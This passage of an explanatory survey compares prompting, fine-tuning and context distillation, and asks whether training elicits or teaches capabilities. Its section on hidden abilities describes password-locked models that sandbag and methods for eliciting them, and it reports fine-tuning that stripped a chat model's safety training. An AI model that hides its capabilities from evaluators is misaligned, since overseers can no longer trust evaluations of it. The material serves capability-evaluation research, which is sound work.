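Another approach is to train the model to use reasoning to recall a fact it has memorised. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, this gave higher accuracy on the celebrity reversals than plain fine-tuning, but lower accuracy than putting the facts in the prompt.

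### New strings from the same grammar

Ghosh and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial languages, using 18 open base models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. A grammar generates each string by applying rules with random outcomes. For example, one rule turns a symbol into "9 8 7" half the time and "8 7" the other half. No model could have learned these languages in pretraining, and the task needs no instructions that models might interpret differently.

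Both methods used the same 1 to 1,024 example strings, as far as each model's context allowed. The researchers used the best of 50 epochs for fine-tuning and the best number of repetitions of the examples for prompting, though repeating them made prompting work less well. They didn't search widely for the best learning rate, so fine-tuning may do better than they report. The models then had to distinguish 1,024 new grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones that were one edit away from a valid string.

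With enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model reached an AUC above 0.99. In-context learning usually did worse, although Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 2 7B came close to their fine-tuned versions. With at most 32 examples, which fit into every model's context, the average in-context AUC ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families. Llama 2 7B outperformed the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

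The choice of tokens also mattered far more for in-context learning than for fine-tuning. The researchers wrote the same grammars in digits, Latin letters, and tokens that rarely appear in pretraining data. Qwen2.5-7B had its worst in-context results with the rare tokens, while the fine-tuned version's results changed much less.

The researchers also tested the models on related languages, made by changing one to five rules of the original grammar. Prompting and fine-tuning performed about equally, and both did well only on the language closest to the original. This result may not hold for ordinary text. On MNLI, a collection of English sentence pairs, the researchers found that fine-tuning generalised better than prompting to a different kind of test data. They suspect that some of the models had already been trained on the MNLI data.

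### How both results can be right

A new string from the same grammar comes from the distribution that the model is fine-tuned to match. More examples give a better estimate of that distribution, so the fine-tuned model keeps improving. But a reversed fact never appears as a training target, so a model can reach a very low loss without being able to produce it. If the facts are in the prompt, the model can infer the reversal when asked.

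The changed grammars fit neither description. The example strings give no information about the new rules, so neither method can infer those rules, and a tie is unsurprising.

One of Lampinen and colleagues' own experiments supports this explanation. They invented a procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, loosely modelled on taking a derivative, and tested whether a model could apply it to new combinations of familiar parts. Prompting did better than fine-tuning when there were few examples, but adding more hardly changed its score, while fine-tuning improved steadily with more examples.

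In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), prompting with three examples worked as well as instruction tuning on 5,000. Adding more data improved tuning further but made prompting worse. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 8 to 512 improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy by about 4.7% and o3-mini's by 1.8%. Current models may make better use of long prompts, so the number of examples at which fine-tuning overtakes prompting has to be measured for each model and task.

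Differences between the models probably also explain some of the contrast. Lampinen and colleagues used a commercial model trained to follow instructions, while Ghosh and colleagues used small base models, some of which learned poorly from any prompt.

### Interview questions

Examples can also teach habits that a written instruction leaves out. In *YIELD*, De Lima and Yang (2026) collected 2,281 real interviews, court arguments and oral histories, then had models write the interviewer's next question. They either prompted Llama 3.1 8B with general advice and a sample conversation or fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 83,000 excerpts. The table shows the average length of the questions in tokens.

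| | Academic | Journalistic | Judicial | Oral history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real interviewers | 16.9 | 20.1 | 38.9 | 18.9 |
| Prompted model | 39.5 | 49.1 | 53.0 | 42.9 |
| Fine-tuned model | 11.2 | 12.2 | 29.1 | 11.6 |

The fine-tuned model's questions were too short, but closer to the length of real interviewers' questions in every setting. Fine-tuning also made the model much better at predicting what they asked. For academic interviews, its perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) fell from 46.9 to 10.9, an improvement of about 2.1 bits per token.

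More human-like questions were not necessarily better. Crowd workers rated the prompted models' questions above the real ones on all five criteria. On how well the questions moved the conversation forward, the prompted models scored 4.25 out of 5, the real questions 3.89, and the fine-tuned models 3.65.

The prompt contained one sample conversation and the training set tens of thousands of excerpts, so this was not a comparison of the same material in the prompt and in the weights. The prompt was also generic. It describes an oral history interview and seems to have been the same in all four settings. De Lima and Yang argue that longer instructions can't reliably close the gap, but they didn't test a simple limit on length.

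### Training a model to do without its prompt

Context distillation combines the two methods by training a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. Let c be the prompt, x a user's input, θ the original weights and θ′ the new ones. The usual objective is to minimise

E[ KL( p(y | c, x; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ′) ) ]

where E is the average over inputs. In practice, a developer takes these steps:

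1. Collect inputs like those the model will receive, or have a model write them.
2. Run the original model on each input with the prompt in place, and record its answer and its probabilities at every position.
3. Train a copy of the model to give the same probabilities along the same answer, with the prompt removed.

At each position, the KL objective's gradient on a token's logit is the copy's probability for that token minus the prompted model's, so it is zero when the two match. Developers can also train only on the tokens that the prompted model sampled, as *RoDeL* (2026) notes, but this uses less information. If the prompted model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.46, 0.22 and 0.32, a sample contains only one token, while the KL objective uses all three probabilities. *Cartridges* (2025) found that, on the same synthetic data, the KL objective raised accuracy on LongHealth, a set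 of questions about fictional patients, by 3.7 points compared with training on the sampled tokens alone.

According to *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), early versions of context distillation, from 2021 and 2022, trained a fixed context, such as a constitution or a persona, into the model. Lampinen and colleagues use a similar idea. A model reads the material in context, and the inferences it writes are added to the training data.

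A newer version lets the copy write the answers and reverses the direction of the divergence:

E[ KL( p(y | x; θ′) ‖ p(y | c, x; θ) ) ]

This trains the copy on the kinds of text it will produce, including its mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, compared this method with the usual version. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of their tests.

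| Task and model | No prompt | Prompt | Distilled, usual version | Distilled on the copy's own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Harmful content, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Sokoban puzzles, Qwen3 4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |

The distilled models did better than the prompted model. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because the distilled models were trained on questions that the prompted model never received. Their scores on the mathematics and puzzle tasks may also be higher because the researchers saved the model every two steps and reported the version with the highest test accuracy. With only 128 puzzles in the test, the standard error is about 4 points, so the lead over the prompted model on Sokoban could be partly luck.

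The prompted model should stay fixed during training. When the researchers updated it together with the copy, accuracy on Sokoban was only 18.8%.

The reversed direction may suit rules and advice better than unfamiliar facts. It did far worse than the usual direction in the earlier experiment with recent news, whereas Ye and colleagues mostly distilled general instructions and problem-solving tips.

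### Documents in the prompt and in the weights

*Where Should a Document Live* (Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) found that distilling documents did not work as well as putting them in the prompt. The comparison used Qwen3-8B and five sets of questions that the model mostly couldn't answer without the documents. Every training method used the same synthetic questions and the KL objective. One method, a cartridge, trains a set of attention vectors that stand in for the document and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

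| Where the document was | Average of five tests | Financial calculations | Technical support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 24.9 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| Prompt | 73.6 | 66.8 | 74.7 |
| Cartridge | 70.6 | 62.7 | 75.8 |
| LoRA adapter | 64.5 | 49.0 | 74.3 |
| All the weights | 59.8 | 41.6 | 76.0 |

Training the document into the weights worked as well as putting it in the prompt for technical support questions, where the answer is usually a passage in the document. It worked much worse for financial questions, which require finding several exact numbers and combining them in a formula. This fits the results on reversals and syllogisms, although the adapter may also have stored the numbers inaccurately.

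The cartridge's success is compatible with the evidence that it is hard to teach a model new skills with trained prefixes, because the model can already look up facts in earlier text. These cartridges were also long, about half the length of the document.

For the results in the table, the researchers had already chosen the right document for each question, but a real system often has to retrieve several candidates. Averaging the LoRA adapters of three retrieved documents lowered the technical support score from 57.4 with one document to 23.5. Training a single adapter on all the documents gave 40.0. When the documents were placed one after another in the prompt instead, adding more of them maintained or improved the score.

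### What distillation loses

A distilled model may no longer work well with the prompt it learned from. When Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) restored the original prompt after distillation in *When Context Returns*, accuracy fell in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task. Models got some questions wrong that they had answered correctly without the prompt. This can happen because the distillation objective constrains the new weights only when the prompt is absent.

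The proposed remedy adds a second penalty for any difference between the distilled model's answers with and without the prompt. With this penalty, the share of correct answers that the prompt overturned fell in 12 of the 14 combinations, and by 7.2 percentage points on average. A developer who trains without such a penalty should remove the old prompt from every system that uses the distilled model, and test what happens when users paste in the same instructions.

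Distillation also copies the prompted model's mistakes, and a reader can no longer check which rule or fact the model is relying on. If a guideline changes, someone can edit one line of a prompt, but changing a distilled model requires more training.

### When training pays for itself

By a common approximation, training on a token takes three times as much compute as reading one. If a developer trains on a total of T tokens to remove a prompt of L tokens, the saving covers the cost after about

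3T / L queries

Training on 7.5 million tokens to remove a 2,000-token prompt would break even after 11,250 queries, not counting the cost of producing the examples, testing the result and hosting another model.

Caching raises the number of queries needed for training to pay off. If every request starts with the same text, the software can process that text once and reuse the results. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) cut inference costs by up to a factor of ten by caching most of the demonstrations and choosing only a few for each query. If caching made the 2,000-token prompt ten times cheaper, training would take 112,500 queries to pay off. But caching doesn't help if the software selects all the demonstrations afresh for each query, as *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) points out.

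Cartridges are another way to save time. Rakotonirina and colleagues estimate that loading ten of them takes 30 to 50 milliseconds, while processing the equivalent 120,000 tokens of text takes 400 to 800 milliseconds.

A developer who is unsure which to use can start with a prompt and improve it while the requirements are changing. Once they settle, the developer can distil the prompt into the weights if there are enough queries to justify the cost.

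| Consideration | Use the prompt if | Use fine-tuning if |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | There are only a few examples | There are hundreds or more, all of the kind of output wanted |
| Inference over the facts | Users will reverse, combine or calculate with them | Users want outputs like the examples, or the training data spell out the inferences |
| Cost per query | Queries are few, or the software can cache a fixed prompt | Many queries would repeat the same long prompt |
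| Frequency of change | The material changes often or differs between users | The material stays the same for months |
| Reversibility | Someone may need to remove a single fact or rule at once | Removing the whole change is enough, for example by detaching an adapter |

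## Telling whether a capability was drawn out or newly taught

If a model's score rises after prompting or fine-tuning, the model may have gained a new ability (teaching) or begun to use one it already had (elicitation). As the example of the two solvers showed, the score alone often doesn't show which happened. The difference matters because elicitation usually takes far less data. If a few examples can bring out an ability, many people could do it, including those who want to use the model to cause harm.

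### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that turning a base model into an assistant is mostly elicitation. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment then teaches it which "subdistribution of formats", roughly a style of answering, to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

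"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, most of them from question-and-answer sites and wikiHow. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new requests. They judged its answers to be at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Bard's in 58%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to Alpaca, which was fine-tuned from the same base model on 52,000 examples. In tests with a smaller base model, training on up to 16 times as much data did not improve the results, but training on more varied requests and better answers did.

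The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from conversations. LIMA's 1,000 training examples each had only one exchange, yet the model could refer back to earlier parts of a conversation. It still failed to follow the user's request within three exchanges in six of ten test conversations. When the team trained a new version with 30 sample conversations added, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty examples seem too few to have taught a model to hold a conversation from scratch.

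The test was small, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial assistants. The main comparison measured which answers people preferred, and people can prefer a wrong answer that is well presented.

### Scores that keep rising

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on tasks with objective scores. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, multi-step questions or instruction following. The scores kept rising roughly as a power law,

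P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is the score, D is the number of examples, and b is a constant that depends on the model and task. If b is 5, doubling the number of examples multiplies the score by about 1.15, so a score of 40% becomes 46%. Such a law can hold only over a limited range, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o then chose the better of the two models' answers, with ties allowed.

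| Task | Accuracy, LIMA examples | Accuracy, task examples | Judge prefers LIMA version | Judge prefers task version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge nearly always preferred the model that was wrong 85% of the time. Preference ratings can therefore make a change of style look like competence, so the evidence from LIMA is weaker for anything beyond chat.

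To find out what the extra examples improved, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the errors in the models' wrong answers. Formatting errors had largely levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. This is good evidence that a handful of examples doesn't bring a model to its best performance. It doesn't prove that the extra examples taught the models a new capability because, as with the two solvers, training may only have made good reasoning more frequent.

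Training on new facts is a clearer case of teaching. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on 100 news events from after its pretraining data ended, and its accuracy on direct questions about them rose from 8% to 65%. Pretraining can't have supplied most of these facts. But the training set contained the same direct questions, so the model could memorise the answers. On questions that required a further step, such as naming the father of the year's most-streamed singer, accuracy rose only from 12% to 37%.

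A version already trained on multi-step questions scored 27% on these harder questions before training on the new facts and 55% afterwards. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that training in reasoning helps a model absorb new facts, but this 28-point gain was close to the base model's gain of 25 points. When the facts were in the prompt, the difference was larger, with gains of 44 points for this version and 22 for the base model.

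### Changing only the output layer

A model's last step multiplies an internal vector, h, by a matrix, W, to produce the logits. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain through a change to this matrix alone. They kept the rest of a Llama 2 base model fixed and trained an addition, ΔW, so that the probabilities from

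(W + ΔW)h

came as close as possible to those of the chat version. Everything the model computes before the last step stayed the same.

| Model | School mathematics, correct | Harmful requests, harmful responses | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 66% | 34% |
| 7B base, new output layer | 14.0% | 0% | 66% |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 80% | 23% |
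| 13B base, new output layer | 22.6% | 0% | 55% |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 0% | 71% |

The new output layer eliminated the harmful responses in this test but achieved, on average, only 58% of the chat models' gain in mathematics. In one example, the base model with the new layer correctly worked out the costs of three purchases step by step, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. It had adopted the chat model's layout but could not add as accurately. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment also involves deeper changes, probably to reasoning and the use of context.

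Another of their experiments suggests that some of the gain in mathematics came from elicitation. They trained a correction that used only the base model's highest logits, so that it would also work on a model of a different size. A correction learned from the 7B models raised the 7B base model's score from 3.7% to 11.1% and the 13B model's from 6.6% to 16.8%. Since the correction came entirely from the smaller models, the 13B model's higher score must depend partly on ability it already had.

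Some of the gain that the output layer couldn't reproduce may also come from elicitation. A change in an earlier layer could bring out an existing skill whose results don't normally reach the last vector in a usable form. The output layer also has many numbers to change. In Llama 2 7B, W contains about 131 million, three times as many as the rank-16 adapter in the earlier estimate of LoRA's capacity.

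### The shortest program that reaches a score

The arguments so far use different signs of superficiality: few examples, a change of style, or a change to one layer. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these with one quantity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define task complexity as

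C(T_δ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

They restate the hypothesis as the claim that many useful tasks need a very long program without the model but only a short one with it.

A program can adapt the model in several ways:

- It can contain a prompt and place it before every question.
- It can contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering.
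- It can contain the finished weights of an adapter.

The model can compress the text of a prompt or training example. A token that it gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is also the token's loss in bits. If every token in a 300-token prompt has a probability of one in eight, the prompt takes about 900 bits. The program's own code adds to the length, but standard software libraries and the work of finding the program don't count.

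Without adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, roughly a short paragraph of plain text) raised OLMo3-32B to 72.2%. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised OLMo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest. This ordering makes sense because a prompt can identify a task in very little space, while an adapter has to store its weights. A program with training examples can recompute the weights from the data, which may be much smaller than the weights themselves. For SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, storing one bit per weight would take about 3 billion bits, while the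 whole mathematics training set took about 30 million.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. Pretrained OLMo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, a test of instruction following. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits hardly improved either score. Post-training therefore cut the length needed by a factor of hundreds on GSM8K and thousands on IFEval.

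Some of this reduction may be specific to the tests, since the post-training data included the training sets for both tests. A shorter program also doesn't show that post-training taught the model nothing, because anything post-training added is now part of θ and isn't counted in the program's length. The best score SmolLM3 reached on GSM8K also rose after post-training, from 58.4% to 82.8%. That gain could come from new ability, or from existing ability that the study's methods failed to bring out of the pretrained model.

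### Whether the new definition answers the critics

Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond to Raghavendra and colleagues by arguing that a higher score may simply require more information. OLMo3-32B reached 72.2% with about half a kilobyte of information, but the best result they cite for the model on this test, 78.4%, took about 151 kilobytes, nearly 300 times as much. Scores can therefore keep rising with more data even though a very short program produces most of the improvement.

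This reply reconciles the hypothesis with the rising scores but also makes it harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to decide how short the program must be, or how high its score, for an adaptation to count as superficial, so they report the whole trade-off between length and score. A reader can call the adaptation superficial if 72% is good enough for them, but not if they require 95%.

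Unlike Chen and colleagues, they see no reason to restrict superficial knowledge to what a change in the output layer can bring out. When they trained only the output layer of OLMo3-7B, the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than those from their other methods. That changing the output layer failed to reproduce a chat model's mathematical performance is therefore weak evidence that the base model lacked the ability.

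Researchers can only find upper bounds on task complexity, because no procedure can compute the length of the shortest program in general. If they need a gigabyte to reach some score, someone else may later reach it with a kilobyte. They also can't measure how long the program would have to be without the model, so they can't calculate how much information about the task the model contains.

A short program doesn't guarantee elicitation either, so its content matters as well as its length. A prompt of a few hundred words can teach a model a method it has never seen by describing it, provided the model can follow the description.

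### Measuring what a model learns from its examples

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model learns from its training examples that also helps it predict new ones. Their measure is the excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓᵢ − n · L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum includes only the first pass, even if training lasts several epochs.

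Suppose the losses on four examples are 3.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the final test loss is 0.4 bits. Then

EDL = (3.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5) − 4 × 0.4 = 5.0 − 1.6 = 3.4 bits

The first example contributes 2.6 of these bits, because the model predicted it much worse than the finished model predicts new examples.

The subtraction removes uncertainty that training can't reduce. If each label is chosen at random from 16 options, a well-calibrated model has a loss of 4 bits on each new label, however long it trains. Both terms are then 4n bits, so the EDL is zero, even if the model later memorises every training label.

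*The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a similar way of counting on data with a known amount of information. The model had to learn 128 pairings, each with one of 16 labels. The labels contained 512 bits if each was chosen independently at random, and as little as 4 bits if one random choice determined them all. Estimates based on successive predictions ranked the datasets correctly and came within a factor of 1.1 to 3.5 of the true amount. The number of bits needed to store the fine-tuned change did not follow the same order, so the information in a dataset and the size of the change it produces are separate quantities.

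### How elicitation and teaching differ on this measure

When fine-tuning elicits a capability the model already has, the EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows, because the first few examples identify the task and the rest add little. When it teaches a new one, the EDL per example may rise at first, because early examples don't yet help the model predict new ones. The total EDL is also larger for the same improvement.

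Invented numbers illustrate the pattern. In the elicited case, the losses begin as in the calculation above and then stay at 0.4 bits. In the taught case, the loss stays at 3.0 bits for the first five examples, falls to 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5 on the next three, and totals 4.6 bits over the eight after that. The test loss in the taught case is 3.0 bits after training on four examples, 1.0 after eight and 0.4 after sixteen.

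| Number of examples | Elicited: total EDL | Elicited: per example | Taught: total EDL | Taught: per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.4 bits | 0.85 | 0 bits | 0 |
| 8 | 3.4 bits | 0.43 | 13.0 bits | 1.63 |
| 16 | 3.4 bits | 0.21 | 19.2 bits | 1.20 |

Both models end with the same test loss, but the taught one has absorbed almost six times as much information.

A single example can be enough to elicit a capability if the model only has to learn which of its abilities to use. In Donoway and colleagues' example, the right answer to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one sample answer rules out the alternatives. Teaching a new capability may require examples of many separate concepts. If a task involves ten equally common concepts, it takes about 29 random examples on average to see each at least once, and the model will do badly on any it hasn't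 seen yet.

Donoway and colleagues report experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with several model families. In one, they first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, in a different notation. Learning the target task then followed the elicitation pattern instead of the teaching pattern and took 10 to 100 times less information. This is good evidence for the measure because the researchers knew the model already had the skill. *Bits That Count* also finds that, in elicitation, a few bits from a single example can often be enough to reach much of a model's best performance.

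If a model has to learn an answer format as well as a skill, learning the format produces an early burst of improvement that looks like elicitation. Researchers can avoid this by scoring only the answer. EDL also depends on the learning rate and other training settings, so a comparison between two tasks should use the same settings for both.

A lower test loss also doesn't always mean better answers. Zhou and colleagues found that LIMA's answers improved during training while its perplexity on held-out text got worse. In such a case, EDL would understate the improvement users see.

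EDL is an average over a distribution of inputs, so a rare ability can also have little effect on it. A rule that saves one bit on 1% of inputs adds only about 0.01 bits per example to the expected improvement. Someone looking for a rare but dangerous skill should therefore test the model on questions that require it.

### Training a hundred weights

Another way to limit how much fine-tuning can teach is to train very few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The pattern held across tasks, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

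At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 1,600 bits. That is far too little to hold a general ability to solve mathematics problems, so most of what produced the improvement must already have been in the other weights. However, "up to half" describes the best cases. The method also provides better evidence for elicitation than for teaching, because when a task needs many trained parameters, the model may lack the ability, or the randomly chosen parameters may be a poor way to reach it.

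### Models with hidden abilities

It is hard to tell when elicitation has failed on an ordinary model, because nobody knows for certain which abilities the model has. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by using models that show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. Researchers can then test whether an elicitation method raises the model's score without the password to the score it gets with the password.

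On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, the multiple-choice test, needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter contains less information than a full solution. Demonstrations from one area often brought out abilities in others, even when those abilities had different passwords. This suggests that training on one subject can reveal abilities the tester has no examples for.

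Fine-tuning worked less well with poor demonstrations. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often scored well below what they achieved with the password. More demonstrations of the same quality didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this result weakens the conclusions from an Anthropic evaluation of Claude 3, which tested for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. The problem will be worse for abilities that exceed those of the people or models that write the demonstrations.

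If good demonstrations aren't available but a tester can recognise a correct answer, the tester can use reinforcement learning instead. It recovered most of the hidden performance in coding when the model's visible answers were sometimes right. It did much worse in mathematics, where one locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

Naturally hidden abilities may be harder to bring out than these artificially hidden ones. Most of the locked models had learned to hide their abilities through fine-tuning, which can be relatively easy to undo. In a test with very small models, those that had hidden an ability from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as those fine-tuned to hide it, though still not many.

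Greenblatt and colleagues say their models are a poor test of prompting because they did nothing to make the models resist clever prompts. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning directly, using password-locked models and a more resistant kind. Prompting brought out the hidden ability of both kinds on multiple-choice questions, but on coding tasks only fine-tuning worked on the more resistant models.

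Steering, which changes a model's internal vectors as it runs, failed on the multiple-choice questions in the same study. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) later reported that a better form of steering matches fine-tuning on password-locked models, though not on the more resistant kind. So when a method fails to draw out a capability, a better version of that method may still succeed.

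Hofstätter and colleagues also found signs that combining methods improves the results. They recommend fine-tuning wherever it is possible.

### When prompts alone find nothing

Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts to see whether a model can help with a dangerous task, samples 50 answers to each, and finds no useful answer among the 1,000. The average success rate across those prompts is then probably below about 0.3%. The test doesn't show what a different prompt would produce, or what the model could do after fine-tuning on ten good examples.

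Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes elicitation as a procedure for finding an upper bound on how well a model might do a task. Unsuccessful prompts give only a lower bound, since the model can do at least as well as its best answer. A tester would need reason to believe that no other method would do much better before treating their failure as proof that an ability is absent.

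Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying the ability itself. For example, the prompt may ask the model to act as a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. Under this definition, it is difficult to show that a model lacks an ability, because there are too many prompts to try them all. The definition also excludes abilities that fine-tuning could bring out but no reasonable prompt could, and these matter if other people will be able to fine-tune the model.

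Refusals can also make a dangerous ability look absent to a tester. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on a dataset known to weaken its safety training. The share of harmful responses to harmful requests rose from 0% to 96%, while the model's score on MMLU hardly changed.

A stronger test would include fine-tuning the model on a small set of high-quality demonstrations and scoring it on separate questions. A steep rise in the score after a few examples suggests that the model already had the ability. The tester can check this by using the same examples to train a model known to lack the ability. If that model improves just as much, the examples probably taught the ability.

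For a decision about releasing a model, how much data and expertise it takes to produce a dangerous behaviour may matter more than whether the process counts as elicitation or teaching. Almost anyone who can fine-tune the model could produce the behaviour if ten demonstrations are enough, but the data is a much larger obstacle if it takes 100,000 examples that only specialists can write. Fine-tuning on a small set doesn't measure what the model could do with additional tools or a much larger training run, so those need separate tests.

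## Raising success on hard tasks

A model may solve a hard problem in a few of many attempts, or fail in as many attempts as are practical to run. Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k samples, distinguishes these cases. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) use it to sort mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needs to get a correct answer. Their "frontier" problems take 33 to 256 attempts, and their "beyond" problems remain unsolved after 256.

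Prompting and fine-tuning can greatly raise a model's success rate on a problem it already solves occasionally, because they only have to make the successful kind of answer more common. Suppose a change multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 20. A success rate of 2% rises to 29%, but a rate of one in a billion rises only to one in 50 million, so a thousand sampled answers will almost certainly all be wrong. To solve a problem that hard, the model usually needs an idea or a skill that its answers practically never contain.

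Lucky guesses can make the two cases hard to tell apart. Answers on AIME, the American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of finding the right answer within 256 attempts. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) examined 50 problems that a model had missed 64 times with its thinking mode off. In 192 further attempts, the model gave the right answer to 48% of them at least once, but a judge model accepted its reasoning on only 16%.

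### A ladder of competition problems

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, measured how much supervised fine-tuning could improve Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They divided the problems into four levels by how well existing models did on them. They fine-tuned the model for five epochs on long DeepSeek-R1 reasoning traces that ended in a correct answer, then tested it at least eight times on each problem. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

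| Training traces | Easy (4 problems) | Medium (10) | Hard (12) | Hardest (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 200 | 78.1 | 58.8 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 500 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0 |
| 114,000 | 100 | 95.0 | 47.9 | 0 |
| 1 million | 100 | 97.5 | 64.6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 itself | 100 | 98.8 | 78.1 | 9.4 |

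The models with 114,000 and 1 million traces are OpenThinker and OpenThinker2, which other developers had fine-tuned from the same starting model.

On the medium problems, 500 to 1,000 traces produced almost all of the improvement. The subject of the traces hardly mattered, since models trained only on algebra, only on logic puzzles or only on number theory all scored about 90%. Length and style did matter, as scores were lower when the traces were short or came from a Gemini model. A thousand examples on any one subject can't have taught the model much new mathematics, so they more likely elicited existing skills by getting it to reason at length and check its work.

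The words that change after such training fit this explanation. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's traces with much smaller ordinary models. Their predictions differed most at the start of sentences, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". When the large model began sentences and a smaller one finished them, the pair kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance on four tests. However, the differences persisted throughout long answers, whereas those between chat models and base models fade, so Li and colleagues consider reasoning less superficial than chat style.

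Sun and colleagues say accuracy on the hard problems levels off at about 65%. The model trained on a million traces achieved that score, the highest of any fine-tuned model, so the results are better evidence of slowing gains than of a ceiling. Most of these scores are based on only 96 attempts at 12 problems. QwQ, a model trained with reinforcement learning, reached 71%, and STILL-3, which can run Python code, reached 73%.

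The fine-tuned models could occasionally solve many of the hard problems. A model trained on 1,000 geometry traces averaged 59% accuracy on all 30 problems but solved 90% of them at least once in 32 attempts. R1 averaged 79% and also solved 90% at least once in eight attempts.

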